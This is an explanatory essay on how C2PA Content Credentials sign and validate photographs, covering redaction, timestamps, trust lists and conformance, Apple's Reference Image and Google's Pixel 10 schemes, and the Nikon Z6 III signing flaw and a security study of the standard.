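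A claim can list its assertions as "created" or "gathered". Created assertions come from the signer, which is responsible for them. Gathered assertions come from elsewhere, such as a person typing in a caption. The signature shows that nobody has altered a gathered assertion since signing, but C2PA does not attribute the assertion's content to the signer. If Nora types the wrong street name into the agency's editing program and the program lists the caption as gathered, the program's maker has not vouched for the street name.

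### Fitting the record inside the file it describes

The camera normally stores the manifest inside the picture file. The manifest contains a hash of that file, so adding the manifest would change the file and the hash would no longer match. To avoid this, the image hash skips the bytes where the manifest sits, and the assertion records where those bytes start and how many there are.

Suppose the finished file is 6,040,000 bytes long, and the manifest takes up 40,000 of them, starting after the first 20. The camera hashes the other 6,000,000 bytes, which are the first 20 and everything after the manifest. A checker reads the manifest's starting position and length, skips those bytes and should get the same hash.

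The camera does not know the manifest's size until it has signed it, so it works in several passes:

1. It writes the image-hash assertion with zeros for the start and length of the gap, plus some spare bytes.
2. It adds a temporary claim and reserves space for the signature. C2PA recommends 25 kilobytes of padding, because the certificates and a timestamp have to fit there too.
3. It puts the unfinished manifest in the file, which fixes the position of everything else.
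4. It fills in the gap and the hashes, signs the claim, and trims the padding so that the manifest stays the same size.

If the signature turns out to be too big for its space, the camera starts again with more padding.

The image hash does not cover anything in the gap. The assertions, claim and signature are protected separately, but the padding is not, so software must ensure that changes to it cannot alter how a program displays the picture. C2PA also prefers a single gap, since extra ones would give an attacker more places to insert material. For JPEG files, it now recommends a variant that works on the same principle but hashes the file's named segments instead of ranges of bytes.

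### Exif and IPTC fields

Long before C2PA, cameras stored details such as the camera model, exposure, date and GPS position in a standard set of fields called Exif. News organisations add captions, credits and copyright notices in fields defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). These fields are useful for organising pictures, but ordinary Exif and IPTC data are not signed. Anyone with a free metadata editor can change the recorded location of Ana's photograph to another city in a few seconds, and nothing in the fields will show the change.

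A Content Credential can protect the same information, but how well depends on where the camera puts it. If the camera copies the GPS position into a created assertion, the signer vouches for it. If the position stays in the Exif field and the image hash covers that field, a later change makes the check fail, but the signer has not vouched for the original position. Version 2.2 and later also allow the image hash to leave out the traditional metadata. Someone can then edit the Exif position without breaking the credential, and the validator only notes that the hash left out more than the manifest. C2PA recommends that software copy any supported values it can vouch for into a signed assertion.

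One file may therefore have two GPS positions, one signed and one not. A photo program that reads only Exif will display the unsigned one, even if someone has changed it.

### The agency's crop

When Nora opens Ana's photograph, the agency's editing program validates it and saves the result. After Nora crops the picture, the program writes a second manifest. One assertion in it records that the program opened an existing picture and cropped it. Another, the ingredient assertion, identifies Ana's original as the parent and contains the validation result and a hash of Ana's manifest. The program then hashes the cropped image, writes a new claim and signs it with its own key.

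The program also copies Ana's manifest into the new file. The file now has two manifests. The last one describes the cropped picture and is the active manifest. If Nora had combined two photographs, the record would list both as components, each with its own history. C2PA compares the result to a family tree.

Tom, who has only the cropped file, can check the active manifest against the picture. He can also check the signature on Ana's manifest, but he can't check its image hash, because the file no longer contains the pixels that Nora cut off. He has to trust that the agency's program checked the original properly when Nora opened it. Anyone who gets the original from Ana can repeat that check.

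The newspaper publishes the cropped picture with a caption. If it leaves the image unchanged, it can add an update manifest, which has no image hash and refers to the agency's manifest. An update manifest may record only a few kinds of action, such as publishing or editing metadata. If the newspaper resizes the picture, it needs an ordinary manifest with a new image hash.

The history may have gaps. If someone crops the picture in a program that does not support the standard, the old image hash stops matching and nothing records the crop. If that person then opens the file in a program that supports the standard, the program records the failed check and signs a new manifest. C2PA holds that the new signer "implicitly attests" to the missing crop, so anyone who trusts that signer can still trust the file. This is a lot to infer from a signature, since the new signer may not know what happened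 before the file arrived.

### What a validator checks

A validator is software that checks a Content Credential and reports the result. C2PA lists the main phases of validation "in no particular order", but some steps have to come before others. For the agency's cropped picture, a typical sequence is:

1. Find the manifests in the file and take the last one as the active manifest.
2. Find its claim and make sure that there is exactly one, with all the required fields.
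3. Find the signature and certificate, and look for a valid timestamp.
4. Check that the certificate leads to an authority on the validator's trust list.
5. Check the signature on the claim, and whether anyone has revoked the certificate.
6. Hash each assertion and compare the result with the hash in the claim.
7. Check the ingredient, including the link to Ana's manifest.
8. Hash the picture, skipping the gap, and compare the result with the image hash.

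The validator reports a code for each result. The table shows what happens if somebody tampers with the cropped picture.

| Change | Result | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Alter one pixel | The picture does not match the image hash | assertion.dataHash.mismatch |
| Alter the time in an assertion | The assertion does not match its hash in the claim | assertion.hashedURI.mismatch |
| Alter the time and its hash in the claim | The signature fails | claimSignature.mismatch |
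| Alter both, then sign with a home-made certificate | No accepted authority stands behind the signer | signingCredential.untrusted |
| Delete an assertion | The claim lists something that is not there | assertion.missing |
| Delete every manifest | There is nothing to check | Usually none |

The code for an altered pixel does not show whether somebody changed the picture or attached the wrong manifest, because the hash fails to match in both cases.

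If the file contains no manifest, the validator can check places such as a web address in the file's metadata or a file with the same name and the ending ".c2pa". It reports an error if the file points to a remote manifest that it cannot fetch. If it finds neither a manifest nor a pointer to one, it has nothing to report unless a watermark or fingerprint helps to recover the record. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that they should assume nothing from the absence alone.

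C2PA sorts manifests into three grades. A Well-Formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A Valid one also has a signature that verifies, made with a certificate that was in date and had not been revoked. A Trusted one is Valid, and its certificate can be traced to an accepted authority. The software library described in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2* makes the same distinction between Valid and Trusted.

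These names are easy to confuse with PGP's terms. In PGP, a key is valid if it belongs to the person it names. A Valid C2PA manifest doesn't establish that the signer is the person named in the certificate, because the signer may have made the certificate themselves. PGP's validity is closer to C2PA's Trusted, and C2PA has no equivalent of PGP's trust in an introducer's judgement.

A sample report in C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*, a companion to version 2.4, lists five successful checks, including the signature and the image hash. It also lists two failures: the validator does not recognise the signer's authority, and the history should begin with the creation or opening of a file but does not. Ordinary readers need an app to simplify such a list. C2PA advises apps not to display information from a manifest that isn't Valid. Apps that display it anyway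 must add a warning and must not attribute it to the signer.

### The synthetic flood picture

An image generator can use the same format to label its output as synthetic. If the generator that made the picture with the higher water supports the standard, it writes an assertion with the action c2pa.created and the source type trainedAlgorithmicMedia, the value that C2PA prescribes for AI-generated files. This value comes from a list that IPTC maintains for the news industry, and Ana's camera uses another value from the list, digitalCapture. The generator then hashes the image, lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with the company's key.

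A validator treats this picture the same way it treats Ana's. If someone changes one pixel, the image's hash check fails. If someone replaces trainedAlgorithmicMedia with digitalCapture, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. Deleting the manifest also removes the declaration.

The same value can also appear in an ordinary IPTC field. It is easier to write there, but anyone can change it to digitalCapture without leaving a trace.

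Each action can have its own source type, which helps describe partly synthetic pictures. If Nora uses an AI tool to remove a raindrop from Ana's photograph, the record can show that a camera captured the original and AI contributed to a later edit. This works only if the editing program records the edit. Since version 2.3, C2PA has recommended that programs declare whether their list of actions is complete, so a reader can at least tell a full list from a partial one if the declaration is accurate.

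### Removing information from a signed record

A permanent history can put people at risk. If Ana took the photograph from her window, the GPS position might reveal where she lives. C2PA gives the example of a person who films police violence. A human rights organisation removes the person's identity, a step known in the standard as redaction, before using the video as evidence.

Redaction works because the signature covers the claim, which contains hashes of the assertions instead of the assertions. When Nora's program adds Ana's photograph as an ingredient, it can delete the assertion with the GPS position from its copy of Ana's manifest. Ana's claim stays the same, so the camera's signature still verifies. The new claim lists the deleted assertion, so the validator accepts that it is missing.

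Deleting the assertion changes Ana's manifest, so a hash of the whole manifest may no longer match. Current ingredient assertions therefore also contain a hash of the camera's signature, which redaction does not change. Older ingredient assertions lack this second hash, so they fail the check after a redaction.

Ana's claim still contains the hash of the deleted assertion. If the assertion was short and predictable, somebody could guess its content, hash each guess and look for a match. To prevent this, the camera can add 16 or 32 random bytes to an assertion before hashing it. If the program deletes those bytes along with the rest of the assertion, there is no practical way to test the guesses.

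C2PA limits what people can redact. A manifest cannot redact its own assertions, and nobody may remove an image hash or a list of actions. The protection of the list of actions matters for synthetic pictures because the list includes the source type, so redacting the source type breaks the record. The label of a redacted assertion also remains visible, so Tom can see that the record once contained metadata, but not what it was.

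Redacting the GPS position may not be enough to protect Ana, because the unsigned Exif field may contain the same position, and Nora's program has to delete it separately. The program may also need to redact the thumbnail in Ana's manifest. If Nora crops the picture to remove a bystander's face, the unredacted thumbnail still shows the uncropped scene.

### Trusted timestamps

Without evidence of when it was signed, a manifest stops being valid when its certificate expires. Suppose the camera's certificate expires at the end of 2026 and Tom checks Ana's original photograph in 2030. The signature still matches, but his validator rejects the manifest because it cannot determine whether the camera signed it in May 2026 or somebody used the old key years later.

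A trusted timestamp solves this problem. After signing, the camera sends a hash of the signature to a timestamping authority, an organisation that adds the current time and signs the result. The authority does not need to see the picture. Tom's validator can then confirm that the signature existed on 14 May 2026, while the camera's certificate was still in date, and accept the manifest, even if the authority's own certificate has since expired. If Ana had no internet connection during the flood, somebody can add a timestamp later in an update manifest, but only before the camera's certificate expires.

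Timestamps also help if a thief copies the camera's private key. The certificate authority can revoke the certificate, and pictures with a timestamp from before the revocation remain valid. A validator can check for a revocation by asking the authority online, but an observer may then learn which picture somebody is checking. PGP's keyservers had a similar privacy problem. C2PA makes the online check optional and lets the signer include a recent answer from the authority in the file.

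A timestamp sets only a latest possible time for the signature, so it cannot show when Ana pressed the shutter. If her camera's clock is a day fast, the record will give 15 May as the date of the photograph and 14 May as the date of the timestamp, and anyone who compares the two will see that something is wrong. If the clock is a day slow, the record will date the photograph 13 May, which is compatible with a timestamp from 14 May, so comparing the dates will not reveal the error.

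### A false statement with a valid signature

The photograph from the slow camera passes every check, and the validator grades its manifest as Trusted, even though the date is wrong. Validation compares parts of the file with each other and with a list of authorities, but it does not check the date against when the photograph was taken.

The standard guarantees only that the signed parts have not changed since signing, that the record belongs to the file, and that it was signed with a particular certificate, so C2PA presents Content Credentials as a complement to fact-checking and media literacy. Even these guarantees depend on the mechanism working as designed, and Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

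C2PA's wording makes the limits harder to see. Its glossary defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as untampered, which is closer to what most people call integrity. C2PA also describes a badge to show users that a picture and its provenance are "authentic and intact". Someone who sees that badge on the photograph with the wrong date could reasonably conclude that the date is right.

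The basic record does not establish who Ana is either, because a camera's certificate connects a key to a product rather than to a person, as PGP's introducers tried to do. Tom can learn which model of camera took the flood photograph and which program cropped it. Ana's name may appear in a caption or credit, but the camera's maker does not vouch for it. Separate extensions to the standard let people and organisations add a verified identity. C2PA leaves this optional to protect those who would rather not be named.

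## Who is allowed to sign, and who decides

A Content Credential signed with a home-made certificate can be graded Valid. To be graded Trusted, it needs a certificate from an authority on a trust list. C2PA compiles that list for everyone, so viewers don't have to judge signers themselves, as PGP users did.

### From the camera maker to the trust list

A manufacturer that wants its new camera to produce Trusted credentials first applies to the C2PA Conformance Program, which opened in June 2025. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the applicant fills in a form, signs a legal agreement with C2PA, submits evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answers questions from the programme's staff. If the application succeeds, C2PA adds the camera to a public list of conforming products.

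The manufacturer then needs certificates from an authority that C2PA has approved under a separate set of rules, the Certificate Policy. SSL.com, one such authority, announced its approval in *SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA* (2025). When Ana takes a picture, the camera signs it with a certified key. Tom's validator then traces the certificate back to SSL.com's entry on the trust list.

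The validator checks whether the authority is on the trust list, but does not normally check whether the camera is on the list of conforming products. It relies on the authority to follow the rule against issuing certificates to products that have not passed. If an authority breaks this rule, an unexamined product can produce Trusted credentials.

A separate list covers timestamping authorities, because a dishonest authority could backdate a signature made with a stolen key. All these lists change as applications are approved, and anyone can look up the current entries in C2PA's online Conformance Explorer.

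### What the assurance levels measure

Some products that pass the programme protect their private keys better than others. A program on an ordinary computer may keep its key where malware or the computer's owner could copy it. A phone with a security chip can keep the key inside the chip, which signs without releasing it. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, the programme began with two security levels, and the stricter one requires this kind of hardware protection. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach it. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a Linux Foundation project, mention four levels, presumably because C2PA planned to add more.

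A level indicates how hard it should be to make a product sign something it shouldn't. It describes only one product, but a picture may pass through several. If Ana's camera has the stronger protection and Nora crops the picture in an editing program with the weaker, the cropped picture's active manifest depends on the program's protection.

### The interim list and its replacement

Before the programme existed, C2PA kept an interim trust list, which it describes in its white paper as unofficial and internally maintained. Its Verify website, where people can check files, showed signers on the list as recognised. C2PA accepted new certificates until the end of 2025 and froze the list on 1 January 2026.

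Products can still use the certificates on the frozen list until they expire, and C2PA will always accept content signed while those certificates were in date, under what it calls the legacy trust model. C2PA chose this approach to avoid disrupting existing products, and it expects the expiry dates to push manufacturers towards version 2 of the standard.

Two genuine photographs can therefore get different results if one comes from an older camera with an interim certificate and the other from a newer camera that has passed the programme. A validator that uses only the official list will recognise the newer camera but not the older one. A validator that supports both lists should recognise both cameras, and C2PA encourages developers to show users which kind of certificate a file has.

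### The program that signs and the person responsible

Tom can use a Trusted grade to identify which camera or program signed the picture, but a propagandist could have used the same program. The grade does not show whether the agency or the newspaper vouches for the picture.

The Creator Assertions Working Group, part of an industry body called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, has written an optional extension that fills this gap. Its identity assertion lets a person or organisation add a signature of their own to a record that a product signs. Suppose the newspaper wants to put its name to the flood photograph and the caption. Its publishing software calculates the hashes of the assertions that contain them, and the newspaper signs those hashes. The software stores this signature in an identity assertion, lists that assertion in the claim and signs the claim as usual:

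N = newspaper's signature(hash of the image-hash assertion, hash of the caption assertion)

S = software's signature(claim containing the hash of the assertion that holds N)

N has to cover the image-hash assertion, so a forger cannot copy N from the genuine file and attach it to the synthetic picture. The newspaper chooses which other assertions to cover. If it leaves out the GPS position, it has not vouched for it, although the camera's signature covers it.

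An organisation can sign with a certificate in its own name. An individual can instead use a service that checks their identity document, or their control of a social media account, and signs a statement of what it found. Viewers have to trust the service's check, whereas with Keybase, which also linked keys to accounts, they could repeat the check themselves.

C2PA's list of authorities covers products, so a validator still needs a way to determine whose statements about people to accept. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, keeps a list of news publishers whose identities it has verified, which helps with the newspaper but not with a freelancer. Somebody still has to decide which services are careful enough to identify Ana, just as Nora had to decide whether Omar checked passports carefully.

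### The UK government's trial

Governments have reason to sign in their own name, since a forged official announcement can do harm within hours. In May 2026, a member of the UK parliament asked what the government was doing to authenticate official media cryptographically. The minister replied in June, citing work with media partners, AI tools and verification systems; the reply is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disinformation* (2026). On 6 October, the Cabinet Office's Government Communications team announced that it would test Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks.

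The public, journalists and fact-checkers can check a file with free tools such as Adobe's Inspect. They should be able to see who created it, whether anyone edited it or used AI to generate it, and whether it came from an official channel. A camera's certificate alone cannot show that a file came from an official channel.

The government also wants people to be able to check that nobody has altered its content misleadingly. A validator can list the recorded edits, but a person has to judge whether they mislead. As long as the government signs only some of its content, a missing credential is not evidence that something is fake.

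### The Pixel 10's single-use certificates

A photographer may instead need to show that a real camera took a picture without revealing whose camera it was. A camera that signs everything with the same key makes this difficult, even if its certificate names only the model. Suppose Ana posts a holiday photograph under her own name and later publishes a picture of a police beating anonymously. Anyone who compares the two files will find the same public key and can conclude that one camera took both.

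Google designed the Pixel 10 to prevent this by giving every photograph its own key and certificate. The phone's security hardware first proves to Google's certificate authority that the request for certificates comes from a genuine phone and camera app. The authority then issues certificates that do not identify the phone, and the phone uses each one for a single picture. Ana's two photographs therefore have different public keys, and both certificates lead back to the same authority.

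A stranger with the two files cannot link them by their signatures. The authority might be able to, because it communicates with the phone when it issues the certificates. Google promises not to log information, such as internet addresses, that could connect a certificate to a user, so this part of the protection depends on Google keeping its promise. A reflection in a window or a GPS position that Ana forgot to remove could still identify her.

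### Apple's Reference Image

Apple built a separate system for verified photographs instead of using Content Credentials. Apple (2026) announced Reference Image on 9 September with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, whose main camera sensors can sign what they record. The optional feature was unavailable in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, and people in the European Union could view reference images but not take the photographs for them. Apple lets other companies' apps display the images.

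Apple's main technical complaint about earlier systems is that most sign a picture only after a modern camera has heavily processed the sensor's data to make it viewable. As Apple (2026) explains in a technical post, an attacker can feed false data into the connection from the sensor, or take over the phone's operating system and change the picture before the phone signs it. Signing only the raw data is not enough either, because people cannot view it as a normal picture.

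Apple therefore splits the work between the phone and its own servers. Suppose Ana photographs another flood in November 2026, this time with an iPhone 18 Pro in reference mode.

1. The sensor restarts in a mode that stops its own software from changing the pixels, and signs the raw data as soon as it captures them.
2. A security chip in the phone signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the digital zoom.
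3. The phone stores the result as a "digital negative". It leaves the phone only if Ana decides to have it developed.
4. Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and have Apple's signing service sign it.

Gregory (2026) writes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its own key in the factory and never releases the private half. The servers also check that the sensor and the phone belong together, so a thief cannot simply move a sensor to another device.

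The negative also includes two timestamps. The phone collects one from Apple every 15 minutes on average and requests another after each photograph. If the last one before Ana's picture came at 14:02 and the next at 14:11, she took the picture between those times, whatever the phone's clock showed. A C2PA timestamp sets only the latest possible time of signing. But if Ana's phone had been offline since breakfast, Apple could prove only that she took the picture after breakfast.

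Every reference image has the same Apple signature, so outsiders cannot tell whether two came from one phone. Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026) quotes Apple's post, which says that nobody, including Apple, can see the pictures during processing, and that experts can inspect the software that does the work. Apple can also revoke one photograph or every photograph from a sensor. To revoke all of a sensor's photographs, its system must have some way of linking them, even if outsiders cannot. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected that anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, and asked what the system proves if someone photographs a screen.

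Apple uses a secret AI model to check the raw data for signs of fraud. Gregory, who helped to write guidance on harms for C2PA and received a briefing from Apple, accepts the secrecy because publishing the model would help attackers. But he notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the model looks for photographs of screens.

Apple also argues that C2PA's editing history is vulnerable because a failure at any step can go unnoticed. Reference Image avoids this by not recording edits. If Nora crops Ana's picture, a reader can compare the crop with the reference image, but Apple's signature does not show who cropped it or why. A newspaper that wants to sign the edited version still needs something like a Content Credential. Reference Image is probably better evidence of what the sensor recorded, while C2PA records later edits and works across many companies' products.

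### The case for a central list

C2PA's white paper defends its hierarchy of authorities on the grounds that similar systems have been used for decades. Browsers use lists of trusted authorities to check websites, Adobe keeps one for signed documents, and the European Union has one for electronic signatures. This approach works among strangers and doesn't require users to rate camera makers themselves, which most would be unlikely to do.

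Two differences weaken the comparison between C2PA and websites. A bank has a strong reason to guard its website's key, because a thief could use it to impersonate the bank, but a camera's key sits inside a device whose owner may be the person trying to deceive others. The authority that certifies a website can also check automatically that an applicant controls a web address, whereas C2PA has to judge from documents whether a product will resist tampering by its own user. These differences are a good reason to have a conformance programme as well as a list of authorities, but they also make the programme harder to run.

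### Small makers and open-source programs

The approval requirement probably burdens small producers most. A large manufacturer has lawyers to read the agreement and engineers to document the product's security, while a volunteer project may have no legal entity to sign it. CAcert's experience suggests that paperwork can stop a volunteer project even when its identity checks are sound.

Open-source developers cannot include a private key in the programs they publish, because anyone can read the code, change it and build a new version. They could keep the key on a server that signs pictures on request, but then they would have to pay for the server and find a way to tell copies of the program that report their edits accurately from copies that somebody has altered to misreport them.

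C2PA calls its process "risk-based, transparent and unbiased" and open to the public. The lower security level gives developers some flexibility, and the Content Authenticity Initiative offers free tools for building the software. Developers can also write Valid credentials without permission. That helps people who already know the developer, but it does not help a small camera maker whose customers see a warning about an unknown signer. The strict rules serve a purpose, because Tom would learn nothing from a list that admitted every program. They should be judged by whether a careful small maker can meet them at a reasonable cost.

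### Who controls the list

Zimmermann's complaint that certificate authorities dictate whom people must trust applies to C2PA too. Its members write the standard and sell products that use it. According to the programme's announcement, a Google employee was one of the three co-chairs of the task force that developed it. Google also makes the first phone to reach the highest level and runs the authority that certifies that phone. Google may simply have been ready first because it did much of the work. A competitor that C2PA turned down would still want someone independent to review the decision.

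C2PA's answer is to publish its rules and lists and to include members from many industries. C2PA says an administering authority vets each product, and the public can see which products have passed. Nobody has to use C2PA's list exclusively, and a news organisation could set its own validator to accept additional authorities. But most readers will probably keep the list that comes with their app, as most people do with their browsers, so C2PA's decisions will matter more than their formally optional status suggests.

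### Identification and coerced disclosure

The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, is concerned about what signed records could reveal. The summary of its report, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, acknowledges that the standard lets people redact some sensitive information and calls on developers to make its use voluntary. But it warns that a product may override these protections in practice. The Forum also notes that C2PA's own study of possible harms recognises loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech as risks.

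Coercion is possible even if the cryptography works. A government could order news websites to accept only pictures with a verified name attached, or an employer could demand the full record behind a leaked photograph. Identity assertions would still be optional in the standard, but Ana could not publish without one.

C2PA can reply that version 2.0 removed named people from the core record, that identity is a separate extension, and that the Pixel 10 can sign photos without identifying its owner. These are good answers to the charge that Content Credentials must expose photographers. They also weaken Apple's broader complaint that C2PA can tie an image to a device or a person, because that depends on the product. They are a weaker answer to the World Privacy Forum, which is concerned that other products and institutions may choose to identify people.

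The conformance programme, which the World Privacy Forum's report did not review, could help protect privacy because C2PA can refuse to list a product that breaks the rules. But the programme can enforce only the privacy measures that the standard requires, since a manufacturer can ignore a recommendation and still conform. No technical rule can oblige a government or a website to accept anonymous pictures.

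### Judging signers and paying for mistakes

C2PA and PGP divide the same work very differently.

| | PGP web of trust | C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the signers | Each user | C2PA and the authorities it approves |
| What a certificate normally identifies | A person | A product |
| Evidence needed | One fully trusted introducer, or several partly trusted ones | One listed authority |
| What one bad decision affects | The user who rated the introducer | Everyone whose validator uses the list |
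| Who can correct it | The same user | C2PA, once validators update their lists |

In PGP's terms, C2PA marks every authority on its list as fully trusted on everyone's behalf, so one careless authority can undermine the whole list. A Mozilla engineer gave the same warning about browsers when CAcert applied to join Mozilla's list of trusted authorities.

Suppose 1,000 picture editors must each decide whether to accept a dishonest signer, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If they decide separately, about ten of them will accept the signer. If one committee decides for all of them with the same chance of error, there is a 99% chance that no editor accepts the signer and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of victims is ten either way. A committee that examines products for a living should make fewer mistakes than a busy editor, which lowers the average. But a forger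 who gets past the committee deceives all 1,000 editors at once, so the attempt is worth far more effort.

Central control makes mistakes easier to correct. When attackers flooded the PGP keyservers in 2019, nobody had the power to repair them. C2PA can remove an authority from its list, and an authority can revoke a product's certificates, as happened with Nikon's cameras in 2025. But revocation also penalises honest users. If an authority revokes the certificate for Ana's camera because somebody else abused the same model, her new pictures no longer get the Trusted grade. When an editor using PGP lowers her trust in a careless introducer, the change affects only her own checks.

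C2PA's standard still lets users make some trust decisions themselves. A validator may let its user keep a private "address book" of certificates they trust. If Ana signs with a certificate she made herself and gives it to Nora in person, Nora can add it to her address book, and her validator will accept Ana's pictures without C2PA's approval. This is the direct trust that Zimmermann and Callas described. The standard does not let an entry in the address book be used to vouch for other certificates, so Tom cannot rely on Nora's decision to trust Ana.

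## How a valid credential can mislead

Content Credentials help Tom, the reader abroad, only if cameras sign only the photographs they take. If a camera signs something false, that information also has to reach his validator. Both safeguards failed with one Nikon camera in 2025, and a security study published in April 2026 traced the second failure to C2PA's own rules.

### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new software for its Z6 III camera that included the Nikon Authenticity Service, which was still technically in beta. Registered owners could install a certificate and have the camera sign its pictures with Content Credentials. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust.

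The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a serious flaw in the Nikon Z6 III. The camera can combine several exposures into one picture, and it signed the result without checking that it had taken every exposure itself. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported on 4 September that the camera could sign a picture that came partly from another Z6 III with no certificate. Horshack's first example was only a photograph of a screenshot. About two weeks later he had the camera sign a digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, and an online validator accepted it.

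Horshack gave the camera a false picture to sign instead of stealing its private key. Earlier attacks had relied on stolen keys. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) reports that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the built-in software of Canon and Nikon cameras.

Nikon's email to registered users, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, establishes most of the dates. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and then suspended the service. The email, sent around 18 September, announced that Nikon would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that the credentials on the affected pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. In their April study, Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. September is more likely, at least for Horshack's certificate, because PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve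 the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported on 22 September that the forged pictures already failed validation if the user set the validator to check for revocation.

The suspension itself stopped only new certificates. Owners who already had one could keep signing as long as they did not connect the camera to Nikon's cloud service, because connecting would have removed the certificate. But honest photographers lost the credentials on everything they had signed since the launch. The service was still unavailable a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The camera's October 2026 software update does not include a repair.

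### False input to an honest signer

A camera signs data but has no independent way to compare it with the scene. Jang says a program that signs pictures on an ordinary device can attest only that it received certain pixels, and calls the result "garbage in, gospel out". In nearly all cameras and phones, the connection from the image sensor to the processor is neither encrypted nor authenticated, so someone with physical access to the device can substitute another picture before the data reaches the signing software.

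Stronger protection for the key does not solve this problem. Google warned that even on the Pixel 10, which has a security chip, any claim the phone signs depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI-generated picture that a public validator accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app, even though the app had C2PA's top rating.

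Several engineers have proposed moving the protection closer to the light. In Jang's design, the sensor and the processor first prove their identities to each other, so an impostor sensor gets no further. The sensor then encrypts each frame and attaches an authentication code:

code = MAC(k, frame number, image data)

MAC stands for "message authentication code", a short value that only someone with the secret key k can compute. The processor recomputes it and rejects the frame if the two values differ. Including the frame number prevents an attacker from resending a genuine frame recorded earlier. An isolated part of the processor, which the main operating system cannot read, then develops the picture and signs the Content Credential. A standard for driver-assistance systems already protects the link between sensor and processor in a similar way.

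Such a design would defeat an attack that substitutes the sensor. It would have stopped Horshack's pug picture only if the camera had also required the sensor's proof for every exposure it combined, because the false picture did not come through the sensor. The time and place need separate protection, and Jang wants them to come from trusted hardware instead of the operating system.

Anyone can still get a valid credential for a synthetic picture by photographing it on a good screen. The sensor really did record that light, so every code and signature is correct. A reader raised this objection in a May 2011 comment on Schneier's *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked* (2011), a post about the failure of an earlier Nikon scheme. Buchanan expects forgers to photograph screens if Apple's tighter control of its hardware blocks easier methods. A phone can look for signs that a scene is flat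 by using a depth sensor, a second lens or the slight movement of the hand. That does not help when the genuine subject is flat, such as a letter or a painting, and it cannot detect actors posing in a real street.

### Five security goals

False input is a problem for any signing system. Golaszewski and colleagues asked whether C2PA itself protects a record properly once a device has signed it. The eleven authors come from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the forensics company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the standard, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance programme, and they extend their conclusions to version 2.4. They attribute two security goals to C2PA and add three that they consider essential for any provenance system.

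| Goal | What it means for the flood photograph | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Tom's validator detects tampering with the signed record | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | It detects a change to any byte that the image hash covers | C2PA |
| Timestamp agreement | It arrives at the same signing time as the camera | The study |
| Validator consistency | Nora's validator, with the same version and trust lists, gives the same result as Tom's | The study |
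| Strong file integrity | It detects a change to any byte of the file | The study |

Only part of the work is mathematical. That part used a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer to examine the exchange between camera, timestamping authority and validator. The program assumes an attacker who can intercept, delete and replace messages but cannot break the cryptography, and it works out every essentially different way the exchange can go. According to the abstract of a February 2026 talk by Golaszewski and colleagues, the camera and validator always agree on the assertions, but not on the timestamp. The findings about revocation, conflicting results, unprotected bytes and expiry come from reading the specifications and trying real files in real validators.

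The study concludes that C2PA achieves none of the five goals, whereas the February abstract credited it with making its assertions tamper-evident. The conclusions differ mainly because the study considers an attacker with a compromised key, while the formal result concerns a camera whose key is safe. If a thief can keep signing with a revoked key and validators do not notice, even claim integrity fails, because the thief can write a whole new record. "None" therefore means that C2PA cannot guarantee any of the goals, but most files whose signers kept their keys safe still get the first protection in the table.

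The authors were not neutral when they began. UMBC's project page, *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, already stated that the standard had exploitable vulnerabilities, and Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor has scrutinised the standard since 2021. But their main examples use ordinary files and public validators, so a sceptic can repeat them.

### Revoked certificates and conflicting results

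The pug picture became one of those examples. More than six months after the revocation, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported its signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Both had passed C2PA's programme, and neither showed the user that the certificate had been revoked.

Horshack found that the available tools supported the optional revocation check but left it switched off, and he asked the developers of one tool to turn it on by default. Nikon could do nothing about this because it does not control other companies' validators.

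C2PA's reason is privacy, because the only method it allows is to ask the certificate authority about a particular certificate, which may reveal to the authority which picture someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer revocation lists, which C2PA forbids. The validator downloads the numbers of all revoked certificates and looks for a match on the user's own computer, so the authority learns only that somebody fetched the list. Lists may become unwieldy for phones like the Pixel 10, which uses a new certificate for every photograph. They would therefore need careful design, but their size does not justify leaving out the check.

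Checking tools already reveal a good deal of information, which also weakens the privacy argument. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, points to the study's evidence that websites that check uploaded files receive the full image, its provenance record and the user's IP address. Even a validator that ran on the user's own device contacted a server every minute during a session, which disclosed when an investigator was working and for how long.

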